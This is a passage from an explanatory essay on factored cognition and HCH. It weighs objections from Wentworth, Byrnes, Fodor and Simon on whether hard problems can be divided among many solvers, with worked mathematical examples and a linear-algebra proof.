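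Wentworth also compared a tree of solvers to an infinite bureaucracy. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objected that economists trace most of the inefficiency in organisations to conflicting goals, which copies of one solver wouldn't have. A tree could also have as many coordinators as it needed. Shah added that if each solver asks two subquestions, a tree with 100 levels has about $10^{30}$ solvers and might use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that start-ups of about 20 people with shared aims still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but wanted to know what would still go wrong once everyone had the same goals.

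Another commenter described a household that suggests an answer. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the housemates trusted each other but still spent hours each week negotiating which activities were safe enough. They negotiated much less after agreeing that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house $1 for every microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of infection. The housemates already had much the same goals, but until they put a price on risk, they had no easy way to tell how much a given risk would harm everyone else. Using copies of one solver would remove conflicts of interest, but the copies would still need good interfaces. The household had a good interface because it could measure the risk of every outing in microcovids.

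### When short descriptions leave things out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who used to design technical hardware, is pessimistic about dividing hard problems because abstractions "leak", meaning that a short description of a part omits details that turn out to matter. Byrnes agrees that ten engineers can design something better than any one of them could, but in Byrnes's experience they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole design. Replacing them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project. The best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, which someone who knows only about lasers would not think of. A problem with a chip might disappear once somebody realises that the users need something slightly different.

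*How to partition teams to move fast?* contains a similar dispute about teams. One participant accepts that a team can grow by using narrow interfaces, but says this comes at "a devilish price" in efficiency. The other replies that anyone who directs more than ten people has to split the work somehow, as builders do with foundations, plumbing and electrics.

Byrnes's other objection is that a solver in factored cognition delivers a report and can't speak up later, when something else they know becomes relevant. People at a meeting may sit quietly for an hour and then speak up because somebody has proposed an idea they tried last week. Byrnes thinks the mind works in much the same way. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other knowledge can come to mind when it's needed, for example when the code contains a file path.

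Shared notes can partly fix this. In one version of HCH, a solver can ask an earlier helper more questions or give someone else a pointer to that helper. Somebody still has to know when to ask, but the system could make checking routine. Each time a solver finished, other solvers could check the new answer for conflicts with every earlier workspace. With 200 workspaces this would take 19,900 comparisons, which is feasible if models do them. Finding conflicts that appear only when three workspaces are read together would take 1.3 million three-way comparisons.

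A longer context is a more direct remedy, because a solver that has read all 200 workspaces has a chance of noticing how they conflict. But this works by dividing the problem less, and a model may become less reliable as its context fills up. Byrnes's objections are a good reason to make each piece as large as one solver can handle well, but a weaker reason to avoid dividing problems at all.

### Evidence can come from anywhere

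The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), before anyone proposed factored cognition. Fodor thought that perception is modular, in the sense that it uses only a limited store of information. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. He thought that settling a belief is different, because anything else a person believes might turn out to be relevant, and how well the evidence supports a belief depends on how that belief fits with all the others.

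Relevant evidence can come from unexpected places. A forecast of electric-car sales, for example, might depend on an election in a country that mines lithium, and someone who divided the forecast by type of car might never ask about the election. This can happen however modular the mind is, a question that Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition*, say psychologists have debated intensely for more than two decades.

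If Fodor is right, nobody can be sure in advance what context a solver will need, but that doesn't mean the solver needs everything. People reach conclusions after considering only a few beliefs that seem relevant, and they sometimes miss an important one. A tree of solvers could be more thorough by asking one helper per note whether that note bears on the question.

Weighing all the evidence together is harder to divide. Ought made judging whether a politician's statement is true one of its challenge problems because people often find it hard to explain how they weigh such evidence. Suppose ten news reports are each twice as likely to appear if the statement is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, ten solvers can assess one each, and someone can multiply their answers to find that the evidence favours the statement by 1,024 to 1. But if all ten reports repeat the same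 press release, the evidence favours it by only 2 to 1. Each solver has assessed their own report correctly, but multiplying their answers ignores how the reports are related. Another solver could look for shared sources if somebody thought to ask, but reports can depend on each other in many other ways.

### Is the world hierarchic, or do people miss the rest?

Fodor suspected that the more widely a mental process draws on information, the less anyone understands it. Simon had earlier raised a similar doubt about complex systems in general. If some important systems are complex but not hierarchic, he wrote, we may largely fail to observe or understand them, because analysing them would take more memory or computation than we have. The world might therefore look hierarchic because we overlook whatever isn't. Simon thought the watchmaker argument showed that real hierarchy was at least half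 of the explanation, but he left open how much of the rest was due to our limits.

Past success is a poor guide to how many problems divide. Textbooks are full of problems with neat divisions partly because those are the problems people managed to solve and explain. The problems that are still open may be quite different.

Some direct evidence comes from problems that people solve by intuition but can't describe how to divide. Ought gives the example of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other. A native speaker usually sees the answer at once, but a system meant to work for languages that none of its solvers know couldn't rely on this ability. It might instead try to build up a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all its pairs of phrases. Ought admitted that getting this division right would be much harder than the original task. The brain may well do the job in parts, but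 nobody can yet turn those parts into subquestions, so Simon's worry applies even to ordinary reading.

### Describing the problem differently

A new description can separate coupled parts, as it did for Marengo and Dosi's three choices. Simon noted that the right description can reveal a regularity that was always there but hard to see, though a structure with no regularity at all has no simpler description. Suppose that two numbers change every year by these rules:

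$$x_{\text{new}} = 2x + y, \qquad y_{\text{new}} = x + 2y$$

If one solver keeps track of $x$ and another keeps track of $y$, they have to exchange numbers every year. Now let them keep track of the sum $s = x + y$ and the difference $d = x - y$ instead. Adding the two rules, and then subtracting one from the other, gives

$$s_{\text{new}} = 3s, \qquad d_{\text{new}} = d$$

The two solvers no longer need to communicate. If $x$ starts at 5 and $y$ at 1, the sum is 6 and the difference is 4. After ten years the sum is $6 \times 3^{10} = 354{,}294$ and the difference is still 4, so $x$ is 177,149 and $y$ is 177,145.

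Norman's fridge could have a better panel for the same reason. If the freezer needs $a$ units of cold air and the other compartment needs $b$, the fridge has to produce $a + b$ units and send a share of $a/(a+b)$ to the freezer. A panel that did this calculation could have one control for each compartment, and neither control would affect the other compartment.

A new description can also couple things that used to be separate. If $x$ had to stay at or below 1,000, the solver with $x$ could check that alone, but the solvers with the sum $s$ and the difference $d$ would have to combine their numbers, because $x$ is half of $s + d$.

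Somebody also has to find the new description, which one solver could do here in a few minutes by trying a small case. Starting from 1 and 0, the rules give 2 and 1, then 5 and 4, then 14 and 13, and the difference is always 1. For larger sets of equations of this kind, mathematicians have standard methods made of many small arithmetic steps, so a tree of solvers could use them. But someone had to invent those methods. Many hard problems have no such method, and finding a good description may be most of the discovery. A solver can easily try small cases in 15 minutes, but this works only if a small case shows the same pattern as the large one.

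### The textbook problem again

Ought's example of a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook combines several of these difficulties. Harth discusses one such exercise, from a linear algebra book. The task is to prove that no operator $T$ on a seven-dimensional real space makes $T^2 + T + I$ nilpotent. An operator is a rule that moves vectors while preserving addition and scaling, and $I$ is the operator that leaves every vector unchanged. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times turns every vector into zero.

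The proof is short. When the number of dimensions is odd, there is always some nonzero vector that $T$ merely multiplies by a number $\lambda$. The combination $T^2 + T + I$ then multiplies the same vector by

$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = \left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}$$

This is never less than ¾, so applying the combination again and again never turns the vector into zero.

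This proof is easy to check in parts, but finding it requires thinking of the theorem about odd dimensions. Suppose the book has covered 60 theorems. Sixty solvers could each take one and ask what it implies about the exercise, and one of them might well find the proof without having studied the subject. But if a proof needs three theorems in the right order, there are 216,000 sequences to try. Much of what a student learns from weeks of practice is which theorems to ignore. A student who has done the earlier exercises might seriously consider only five at each step, which leaves 125 sequences.

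A newcomer would need a substitute for that ability. Pointers can supply the definitions and theorems. Ought suggested that solvers also translate the relevant parts of the book into detailed linked statements, so that later solvers could ask whether one statement implies another. Other solvers could work through the easier exercises and record which theorem helped and what in the question suggested it. Later solvers could then consult the resulting guide to the book a few lines at a time. The newcomer would also need to judge whether a half-finished proof is worth continuing, which would be harder to put into a guide.

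Harth was 85% confident that Ought would not demonstrate anything like solving a textbook's hardest exercise through factored cognition, with participants who were new to the subject and had at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the series, Harth would have said 50 to 60%.

Training can replace some of the notes. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a model that learns from many answers can develop an intuition for a subject, including things nobody has written down. A language model trained on mathematics textbooks can use much of their content in every workspace. The difficulty returns when a subject is so new that nobody has written the easier exercises. What a model learns in training is also about as hard to inspect as a student's intuition, so relying on it gives up some of the supervision that made small steps attractive.
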